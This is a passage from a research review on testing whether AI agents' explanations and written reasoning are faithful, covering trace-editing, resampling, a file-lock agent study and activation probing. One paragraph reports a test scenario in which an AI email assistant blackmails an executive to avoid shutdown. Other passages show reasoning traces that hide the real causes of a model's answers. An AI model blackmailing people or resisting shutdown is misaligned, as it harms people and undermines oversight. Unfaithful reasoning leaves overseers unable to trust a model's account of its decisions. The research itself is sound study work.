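**The question is uninformative.** If the model in the lane-change example had asked only about vehicle 2, it would have had no evidence about the real cause. AXIS also removes only one vehicle per query, so it can miss redundant causes, such as the red light and the pedestrian, either of which alone would have stopped the delivery robot.

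**The explanation leaves out earlier evidence.** In round 7 of the AXIS experiments, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and then base its explanation on that result alone. Its scores fell, then mostly recovered in the next round.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the problem can be when nobody tests the summary. The researchers trained three policies to play the survival game Crafter with different rewards, so that one sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one avoided attacking monsters. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then answered 41 questions about the policies. To score each answer, the same model derived five predictions from it, such as "without iron nearby, the agent will do something else". The researchers edited the game state to set up each prediction, ran the policy, and counted the correct predictions.

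| Method | Fluency | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.99 | 14% |
| With explanation tools | 0.99 | 17% |
| With tools, then asked to reflect on its draft | 0.96 | 18% |
| With tools, then testing each doubtful claim on the policy | 0.97 | 46% |

In the last method, the language model splits its draft into separate claims and tests them. If the draft says that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the model can remove the iron from the state and see whether the policy still makes the pickaxe. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail. Reflection alone brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from the tests, which more than doubled the amount of text the model processed. The score also depends on what each explanation claims, because simple claims lead to easier predictions than broad ones.

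The evaluations in this section differ in which errors they could detect:

| Evaluation | Wrong simulator | Uninformative question | Inaccurate summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS: comparison with an expert's description | No | Yes, if the answer misses the cause | Yes |
| AXIS: guessing goals and actions | No | Only if the guesses suffer | Only if the guesses suffer |
| TalkToAgent: choice of tool and checks on code | No | Only if the system misread the request | No |
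| Belouadah and colleagues: soundness and fidelity | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, but not errors in the attributions |
| Crafter: predictions tested on the policy | Not applicable, since the game is the real environment | Only if the predictions fail | Yes |

A low correctness score in the AXIS evaluation could come from a bad question or a bad summary, and a researcher would have to read the queries and results to tell which. The evaluation could not detect errors in the simulator because, as the documentation for Gyevnár and colleagues' AXIS code indicates, the same driving simulator produced the original episodes. For a real car, a basic check would be to run the simulator without altering the scenario and see whether it reproduces the recorded lane change. A simulator that passes this check could still be wrong about what the car would do if vehicle 1 were absent.

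## Editing a language agent's written reasoning

A language agent's reasoning trace appears to explain its action. Researchers test whether the action depends on the trace's content by changing a step, letting the model continue from there, and comparing the new action or answer with the original.

Suppose an agent restocks a shop. Its prompt lists three orders, for 10, 12 and 18 bottles, and adds that 25 bottles are in stock and that a crate holds 6. The agent writes three steps:

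1. The orders come to 40 bottles.
2. There are 25 in stock, so 15 are missing.
3. At 6 to a crate, that takes 3 crates.

The agent then orders 3 crates. A researcher changes "40" to "50", deletes the later steps, and lets the agent write the rest. If the agent now finds 25 bottles missing and orders 5 crates, its order depended on the step. If it still orders 3, the result is much harder to interpret.

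### Early tests

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues intervened on the prompt, not the trace, by giving a model worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The examples biased the model's answers, but its traces gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples, which shows that a trace can omit a real cause.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether the sentences a trace does contain affect the answer. They altered the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests in four ways:

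- Truncation: cut the trace after a given sentence and ask for the answer at once.
- Inserted mistakes: replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue.
- Filler: replace the whole trace with dots.
- Paraphrase: reword the beginning and let the model continue.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which shows that it used the altered sentence. That answer was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%.

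Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Filler did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone could not explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Both findings come from a model that wrote about four sentences per question, far fewer than current reasoning models write.

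Tests of this kind may be unreliable for judging whether a single trace is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared their results with labels marking individual traces as faithful or unfaithful, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.30 for inserted mistakes and from −0.15 to 0.13 for truncation, depending on the model.

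The crudest test for agents removes the reasoning step. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) found that this lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 83.6% to 76.4% on one task but raised it from 70.9% to 78.2% on another. Such scores show whether reasoning helps, but not whether it is faithful.

### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, turned the editing test into an audit for language agents. The audit treats the trace as a structural causal model:

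sᵢ = fᵢ(q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁; θ) + εᵢ

a = fₐ(q, s₁, …, sₙ; θ)

Here q is the user's query, θ the model's parameters, sᵢ the i-th step, εᵢ the randomness of sampling, and a the final answer. (The plus sign is loose notation, since the steps are sentences.) The audit works as follows:

1. Record the agent's trace and answer.
2. Have a second model rewrite one step to contradict the original, for example by reversing a fact or negating a premise.
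3. Let the agent write the later steps afresh and give a new answer, a*.
4. Have a judge model rate the similarity S(a, a*) of the two answers from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness score is φ = 1 − S(a, a*). The audit records a violation if S and the strength of the edit each exceed their own threshold, meaning that a strong contradiction should have changed the answer but did not.

Khanzadeh tested an agent based on GPT-4o, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Every edit reversed the logic of the first step.

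| Queries | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

The sample behind these rates is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 queries but discusses an audit of 30 traces, 76.7% of which were violations. The rates in the table cannot all come from those 30 traces, because even allowing for rounding, they require at least 12, 23 and 5 traces, or 40 in total. The paper also gives no values for the thresholds, so other researchers cannot reproduce the rule exactly.

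Khanzadeh concludes that most of the traces were "reasoning theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determined the answers. In one case, the edited trace began with a denial that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer had a similarity of 0.97 to the original. But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its first answer, which means that it had not ignored its trace in those cases.

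### Ignored or corrected

After "50 bottles", the restocking agent could still order 3 crates in two ways. It could write "15 are missing" without comment, or it could write "Wait, 10 + 12 + 18 is 40, so 15 are missing." In the second case, the planted number changed the next sentence, and that corrected sentence may then have produced the order. Ariadne's rule counts both cases as violations. Editing the first step makes this problem worse because it leaves the most room for a later correction.

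A written correction does not prove that the trace drives the order, either, because the correction may itself be a post-hoc rationalisation.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in the written reasoning of three models solving word problems. They classified the responses by hand, separating recoveries that mention the error from silent ones. All three models recovered more often when a number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. For GPT-4, the larger error led to more open corrections and fewer silent recoveries. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the increase was mainly in silent recoveries. The researchers infer that the two kinds of recovery have different mechanisms.

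In a much larger experiment, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) sorted 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B into three outcomes. All the continuations started from traces that had originally led to a correct answer.

| Questions | Silent bypass | Correction | Error followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General and academic knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
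| Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On the knowledge questions, the language model that judged the continuations classified nearly half of the recoveries as corrections, so anyone who looked only at the answers would have misinterpreted them. But the split between bypass and correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of recoveries classified as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed with each other 97% of the time, but their consensus matched the original judge only 76% of the time, mostly because the judge had counted silent recoveries as corrections. The share of planted errors that the tested model followed is a much more reliable measure than this split.

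The same kind of change to a number misled Gemma more often on harder problems, rising from 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. This complicates Khanzadeh's finding that mathematical answers depend most on the trace, since edits affected Gemma's answers least in grade-school mathematics. The studies used different models and edits, but the subject may matter less than whether the model can solve the problem without its trace.

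Training also affects how often a model follows a planted error. A small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in at most 16.8% of cases on any of the three question sets, compared with 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can also train a model to depend more on its trace. Early edits misled Gemma more often than late ones (33.5% versus 22.5%). An early error has more later steps to affect, and a model may settle on its answer well before the trace ends.

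### How reasoning models respond to edits

If models trained to reason often correct errors planted in their traces, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that they ignore those traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters correct such errors. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model could solve, and intervened at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through each trace. The models wrote eight continuations from each edited trace, about 2.9 million in total.

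The researchers used seven kinds of edit. The table shows how much each changed the trace's length for the smallest model and for QwQ-32B, one of the largest.

| Edit | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +14% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −37% | −44% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +167% |
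| Wrong reasoning step | +32% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +66% | +18% |
| Opening of an unrelated trace | +146% | +35% |

Most models still gave the correct answer in a majority of continuations on nearly every problem, though the smallest model recovered least well. After the researchers inserted a paragraph about American history, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to its problem. Comparing only the final answers would show no effect here, although the edit changed the text and often made it much longer.

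Expressions of doubt seem to help the models recover. A classifier found doubt in about 15% of sentences in unedited traces. The share rose after neutral and misleading edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing lowered the share to about 8% and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though the reworded traces kept their meaning. The older model that Lanham and colleagues tested lost almost no accuracy from rewording.

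To test the role of doubt directly, the researchers added "Wait" after each edit to the logic problems. When the edit was an unrelated opening near the start, this raised the share of problems solved in most continuations by 20.5 percentage points. It added no more than about 3 points for any other edit, perhaps because most models were already close to the maximum.

Recovery depended more on the model that finished the trace than on the one that began it. When QwQ-32B took over edited traces from the smallest model, it solved 97.1% of the problems in most of its continuations. The smallest model solved 67.1% when it took over edited traces from QwQ-32B. Both rates would probably be lower for problems near the limit of a model's ability, which the selection excluded.

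### Controls for self-correction

Several controls help to separate a trace that the agent ignored from one that it corrected.

| Control | In the restocking example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Block further reasoning | Require the order immediately after "50 bottles" | The agent can still recalculate internally from the prompt |
| Inspect the continuation | Look for a sentence that restores 40 | A silent correction leaves no such sentence |
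| Make a neutral edit | Reword step 1 but keep 40 | Rewording can itself affect the result |
| Edit all dependent steps | Write 50 bottles, 25 missing and 5 crates | The prompt still contradicts the trace, and the agent may just copy the last step |

Blocking is most useful when combined with a free continuation. If the order changes when the agent must act immediately but not when it can keep writing, the agent probably corrected the error in the later text. If the order stays the same in both cases, the agent either ignored the step or corrected it without writing anything. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) already used a form of blocking by making the model answer from a truncated trace without adding to it. Jia and Mu avoid asking for the answer in a separate turn, because the model could then solve the question again from the beginning.

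Yee and colleagues' experiments support also editing the steps that depend on an altered number. GPT-4 recovered from the error most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. A consistent error is harder to detect, so an answer that stays the same despite one is better evidence that the model bypassed its written reasoning.

It also helps if an edit implies one particular new answer. An order of 5 crates would show that the restocking agent used the number 50, while an order of 9 might only mean that the edit had disrupted the agent's reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore uses tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from a checklist or rubric, so each edit has one correct result.

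Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching by measuring how often each produced a predicted answer. Their model, Qwen3-4B, followed chains of two to six facts about invented words. Changing a word in the trace produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases. Keeping the original word but patching in the replacement word's activations at a single layer did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for the same patch at a random position.

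The researchers conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps. Part of the gap may exist because the patch is a weaker intervention, since it leaves the original word's activations in earlier layers unchanged. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

The choice of traces matters too. Many of these experiments edit only traces that led to correct answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derive the resulting difference in the measured rate:

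Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where C is 1 if the original answer is correct, A is 1 if the answer changes as the edit requires, and Cov is their covariance. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the edit works as expected on 60 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20. The rate is 75% for the correct answers and 65% overall, so the selection adds 10 points. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, 1,000 arithmetic tasks with the model GLM-5.3, it added 7.4 points. Scoring every trace removes the bias, but this requires a way to compute the right answer to each edited problem.

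### Resampling a step

A planted sentence may fail to affect the answer simply because the model would never have written it. Resampling avoids this by letting the model write the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ in four steps:

1. Keep the trace up to Sᵢ and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. Remove Sᵢ as well and let the model finish the trace another 100 times, starting with a new sentence Tᵢ.
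3. From the second group, keep only the continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ, as judged by a model that converts sentences to numbers and compares them.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers.

The importance of the sentence is

D[ p(A′ | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ],

where A and A′ are the answers with and without Sᵢ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and increases as they move apart. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% of the time with a different one, D is about 0.58.

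One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first favoured 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. At sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply. Truncation did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because a model forced to answer at that point has not yet done the conversion and still gets the question wrong.

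Across 20 traces from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier work had the most influence by this measure. When influence was measured with forced answers, calculations ranked highest instead, though earlier plans may already have made them inevitable. The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it requires. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence requires more than 14,000 for an average trace.

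Resampling a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can bring it back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample again whenever a similar sentence reappears. They call the number of attempts needed to keep the idea out its resilience. They measure the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

The researchers applied this to a test scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some traces, the assistant decided to blackmail him and wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these statements took only one to four attempts and barely changed how often the model chose blackmail (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), even though they look like the obvious motive. Sentences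 in which it planned the blackmail had more influence. The researchers caution that they tested only the text, so self-preservation could still play a part in the model's activations.

Macar and colleagues also compared natural and artificial replacements. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, for example, to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or other traces, had average effects close to zero. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point in the trace had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. (When Mouseli and Moayedi swapped reasoning between two histories, the model had also written all the text itself, though for a different situation.)

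A natural replacement can still be a fat-handed intervention, meaning that it changes more than the researcher intended. When the model writes a sentence expressing doubt, the sentence may also introduce a new plan, and the plan rather than the doubt may change the action. Resampling therefore measures the effect of writing one sentence instead of the alternatives, which is not always the effect of the single idea a researcher wants to study.

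### Total and direct effects

Resampling measures a step's total effect, which includes everything the step changes in the later text. The direct effect is what remains when the later steps stay fixed. In the restocking example, the two can differ completely:

| Step 1 | Steps 2 and 3 | Crates ordered | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bottles | Original: 15 missing, 3 crates | 3 | |
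| 50 bottles | Written afresh: 25 missing, 5 crates | 5 | Total effect: 2 crates |
| 50 bottles | Original: 15 missing, 3 crates | 3 | Direct effect: 0 crates |
| 40 bottles | From the edited run: 25 missing, 5 crates | 5 | Indirect effect: 2 crates |

Here the agent reads the number of crates from step 3, so step 1 affects the order only through the later steps. A researcher who edited step 1 and left the rest unchanged would wrongly conclude that step 1 was irrelevant. If the agent instead corrected 50 to 40 in step 2, the total effect on the order would also be zero, even though step 1 had changed step 2.

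Holding the later steps fixed creates a contradictory trace, and the contradiction may itself affect the model. Bogdan and colleagues instead estimate direct effects by blocking attention from all later text to one sentence and measuring how the predicted words of each later sentence change. In the base-16 problem, this linked sentence 12, where the model decided to recheck its answer, to sentence 43, where it dealt with the conflicting answers 19 and 20. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects, but blocking attention also puts the network in a state it never encountered in training.

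The same distinction applies to causes outside the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint, so that the hint could act only through the copied sentences. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many sentences, so editing any one of them would have revealed little of the hint's effect. The hint also made the model less likely to recheck its reasoning, as shown by the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often in traces written with a hint.

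## Reasoning in agents that must track a changing world

Most of the editing experiments so far used questions with fixed answers. An agent in a changing environment also has to revise its conclusions, because a sentence that was true when the agent wrote it may be false two turns later. Mouseli and Moayedi studied this problem in the alpha.log file task described earlier. A simple program can replay the task's history and work out the state of every lock, so the researchers know whether each command was right.

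### The file task

The agent must archive the unlocked logs and also leave a fourth file, report.txt, locked at the end of the episode. It has up to eight turns and issues one command per turn, such as archiving a file, setting a lock or checking one. The background job flips a lock after the second, fourth and sixth commands without displaying the new setting.

The agent therefore has to count flips, because a second flip restores the original setting, or spend a turn checking the lock.

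A command to move or delete a locked file fails, but the attempt already breaks the rule. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore measure

violation rate = attempts on locked files / all attempts,

where an attempt is a command to move or delete a file that has not yet left its original folder. An agent that makes 20 attempts, 3 of them on locked files, has a violation rate of 15%.

The researchers tested two small open-weight models from the same developer, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can either reason before issuing a command or issue it directly, so the same weights can be compared with and without reasoning.

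### Writing reasoning and keeping it

Reasoning could help this agent in two ways. Writing it lets the model work out the locks just before it acts, and keeping it in the prompt lets the model consult it in later turns. Many agents write reasoning but don't keep it. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template that assembles Qwen3's prompts removes any reasoning from before the user's latest message. The newer Qwen3.8 has a setting that keeps it.

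Mouseli and Moayedi separately varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and what its later prompts kept from earlier turns. The prompts kept either the commands alone, the commands with the short reply around each one (the agent's notes), or everything, including the full reasoning. The environment's messages stayed in the prompt in every case, so the agent always had enough information to work out the locks.

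| Reasons before each command? | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In eight-turn episodes, writing reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 22.8% to 1.9%, a drop of 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the reasoning lowered the rate to 1.4%, but this further drop of 0.5 points is indistinguishable from zero. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two reductions were 10.4 and 1.4 points, though their relative size is less certain. Qwen3-8B completed the task without any violation in 76% of episodes when it reasoned and 44% when it did not, so the agents did not achieve these low rates by avoiding the task.

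In sixteen-turn episodes with seven flips, keeping everything did help, lowering the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the notes made no difference. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test which feature of the longer episodes was responsible.

Earlier reasoning also helps an agent that does not reason at the current step. The researchers took 400 saved decisions for each model and asked for a command without new reasoning. Restoring the earlier reasoning reduced violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B. Some of this improvement came from caution, since Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves with the earlier reasoning in its prompt, compared with 67 when it had only the earlier commands but reasoned at the current step.

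The benefit of keeping earlier reasoning varies by model. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted the reasoning from earlier turns in a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. Qwen3-8B's success rate barely changed (34.4% with the reasoning and 34.9% without), but Baichuan-M2-32B's fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. The result for Qwen3-8B may also depend on the set-up, because *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier reasoning improved this model by about 3% to 5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark.

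Agents may be able to replace old reasoning more easily when they still have the observations behind it. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia et al., 2026) tested two coding agents that normally solved about 73 and 75 of 100 tasks. With all reasoning more than two turns old deleted, they solved 74 and 72, and wrote up to twice as much new reasoning per turn. With those old turns deleted completely, including the results of commands, they solved only 59 and 43.

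### When an earlier note becomes wrong

An agent's note goes out of date when a lock it describes changes. To test how this affects the agent, Mouseli and Moayedi selected 150 saved histories per model in which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked. The note was "unlocked" in half of them and "locked" in the other half. They then compared the agent's next command with and without an announcement that the job had just flipped that lock.

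The table shows in how many of 75 histories the agent tried to move the file. Each cell gives the count without the flip, then the count with it.

| Agent | Note: "unlocked" | Note: "locked" | Update sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 | 0.31 |

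Update sensitivity is the average change in the correct direction, meaning fewer moves when the flip locks the file and more when it unlocks the file. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, this is (5 + 6)/150 = 0.07, so the announcement had almost no effect. Current reasoning made both models respond much more to the announcement, but Qwen3-8B still tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. Qwen3.5-9B did so only once, largely because it checked the lock first in 36 cases.

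Without notes or reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the newly locked file 10 times instead of 31, so the outdated note had contributed to the error. Qwen3.5-9B tried 20 times instead of 17, so there is no sign that its notes did any harm.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the job had flipped the same lock earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the lock had flipped "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the two announcements, so they labelled each one with its position, such as "Event after command 4". In a fresh run of both versions, the labels halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They had no clear effect when the model did not reason. Most of the announcements in these tests were added to saved histories, and the agent might handle flips in a live episode differently.

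Outdated records cause similar problems in other settings. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, gave an older model, GPT-4o, a map of a frozen lake and then moved some of the holes. Although the model could see the current lake at every step, it fell into a hole in 74.4% of episodes with the old map, compared with 28.0% with no map. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that a conclusion drawn from a stored fact can still cause errors after the fact is corrected. Accuracy was 90.7% when the old conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it.

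### What the reasoning has to contain

Reasoning might help only because the extra text gives the network more computation before it acts, or because the text puts the current locks next to the command. Mouseli and Moayedi tested both possibilities by placing different text before the command in 400 saved prompts per model. The table gives violations out of all attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
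|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as long as the model's own reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

These rates are not comparable with those from full episodes, because the prompts all come from the third turn or later and the model always takes its most probable command.

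The dots made no clear difference, so extra text alone does not explain the benefit. The accurate table lowered the violation rate per attempt, but Qwen3-8B also made more than twice as many attempts, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. When given the table, the model checked locks 18 times instead of 155, and it often tried to move files that the table listed as locked.

The table doesn't link each lock to what the agent should do about it. The agents' notes provide some evidence that this link matters. Without current reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 39 of 400 decisions when it had no notes, 24 when it had only the note sentences that gave a lock setting, and 8 when it had only those that combined a lock with an action. The difference for Qwen3-8B was smaller and could be due to chance.

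### Swapping reasoning between histories

In the swap experiment described at the start, reasoning written for an unlocked file often led Qwen3-8B to try to move a locked one. Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs, as often as when the file was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs for either model. The agent had to issue its command immediately after the supplied text, so it could not correct that text in writing. Such corrections complicate many other editing tests. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, also found that actions in a grid world follow reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

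The lock in those pairs never changed after the first message, so Mouseli and Moayedi built harder pairs in which the job flipped the lock once and the agent had to reverse its opening value. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent tried to move the file when it was currently locked, followed by the number in which it tried when the file was currently unlocked.

| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B (122 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (303 pairs) |
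|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 4 | 98 / 13 |
| The model's own | 4 / 37 | 7 / 12 |
| Written for the other history | 39 / 4 | 12 / 7 |

Without reasoning, both models tended to follow the outdated opening value. Qwen3-8B's own reasoning corrected this, and the swap reversed the correction, so the model's action depended on the supplied reasoning even after a state change. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning prevented most of the unsafe moves but did not lead to more correct ones. The model moved so few files either way that the swap gave little evidence of what it acted on.

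### Changing one fact in a finished trace

A swap replaces the whole trace, including the plan. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair across both models. As a control, they put the same words in capital letters.

The edit made Qwen3-8B less likely to answer "locked" when asked about the file. In histories where the file was locked, it also multiplied the probability of the command to move that file by about 67 on average. But the command was so improbable before the edit that the model still never chose it.

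One example suggests that the edit had so little effect on the command because it changed a fact in the trace but left the conclusion drawn from it. The edited Qwen3.5-9B trace contained the phrase "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", followed by the original conclusion that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent left alpha.log where it was and locked report.txt.

The edit measures only a direct effect, like a change to step 1 of the restocking trace with the later steps held fixed, so the lock could still have affected the decision. When the researchers changed the opening value and let Qwen3-8B reason afresh, the number of pairs in which it moved the file rose from 0 to 45. The lock therefore influenced the plan, and the agent then appears to have acted on the plan. The edit also left some statements about the lock unchanged, such as "it's unlocked", which could have weakened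 its effect.

### Correct answers and unsafe commands

A supervisor might hope to catch an agent's mistakes by asking it about the state before it acts. Mouseli and Moayedi asked whether each file was currently locked and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They measured how often a locked file received a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 for files whose lock had not changed since its setting last appeared in the history. After an odd number of flips, the model scored 0.28, worse than guessing, because it favoured the old setting. Its own reasoning raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of flips, with or without reasoning.

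However, failing to track flips is only part of the problem. In full episodes without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files, and 106 of them involved files that the history last showed as locked and that no one had changed since. When asked about the lock in such cases, the model answers almost perfectly.

Activation patching suggests how a model can answer a question correctly and still act wrongly. The researchers ran each model on two histories that differed in one lock, then copied activations from one run into the other. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, copying activations from the part of the history after the lock's setting reproduced up to 57% of the difference in the probability of the move, but at most 19% of the difference in the answer. The answer depended mainly on activations at the words of the question, which are absent when the agent issues a command.

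Reading the lock from the activations has a similar limit. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, identified the lock almost perfectly at the end of the question. But copying only the component that the probe used reproduced at most 2% of the difference in the model's answer.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, found the same gap in a much wider range of tasks, including customer service and web navigation. They tested 17 systems that choose an action without writing out reasoning, and the reasoning model GPT-6.1. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked for the next action and, separately, for relevant facts such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The figure for Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning was 56%.

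Some of those errors may reflect a fact the researchers did not ask about, so they also generated situations in which the facts they asked about fully determined the right action. Even there, models that could answer every question and choose perfectly from a list of the facts were 20 to 45 percentage points less accurate when they had to do both at once. A short program that combined the models' answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

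## Comparing beliefs and values inside the agent with its actions

If a model answers questions about its situation correctly but still acts wrongly, it may not be using that information when it chooses an action, or it may favour a bad outcome. Researchers cannot tell which from its answers alone, but they can get more evidence by reading and changing its activations while it decides.

### Reading activations and changing them

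A linear probe reads a fact from a network's activations using a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k. To score an answer, it multiplies each weight by the matching activation in g and adds the products, so lₖ = wₖ · g. Suppose two activations are 3 and −1, and the weights are (1, 0.5) for "locked" and (−1, 1) for "unlocked". The scores are 2.5 and −4, so the probe outputs "locked".

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may never use it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is given one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no connections to later layers. A probe could read gender perfectly from this neuron, yet the neuron has no effect on what the model writes. A probe may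 also compute a fact itself from raw information in the activations. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on the agent's raw observation and test whether it is just as accurate.

Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. Activation patching replaces activations with those from another run. Steering adds a vector to the activations, such as a probe's weights for the desired answer. Ablation removes one direction, a pattern across many neurons. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, since any large enough disturbance can alter an action.

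### An interchange test

These interventions can also test a hypothesis about the whole computation. A simple algorithm describes a network correctly if the two respond to matching interventions in the same way (interventional consistency). *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this idea, called *causal abstraction*, to neural networks.

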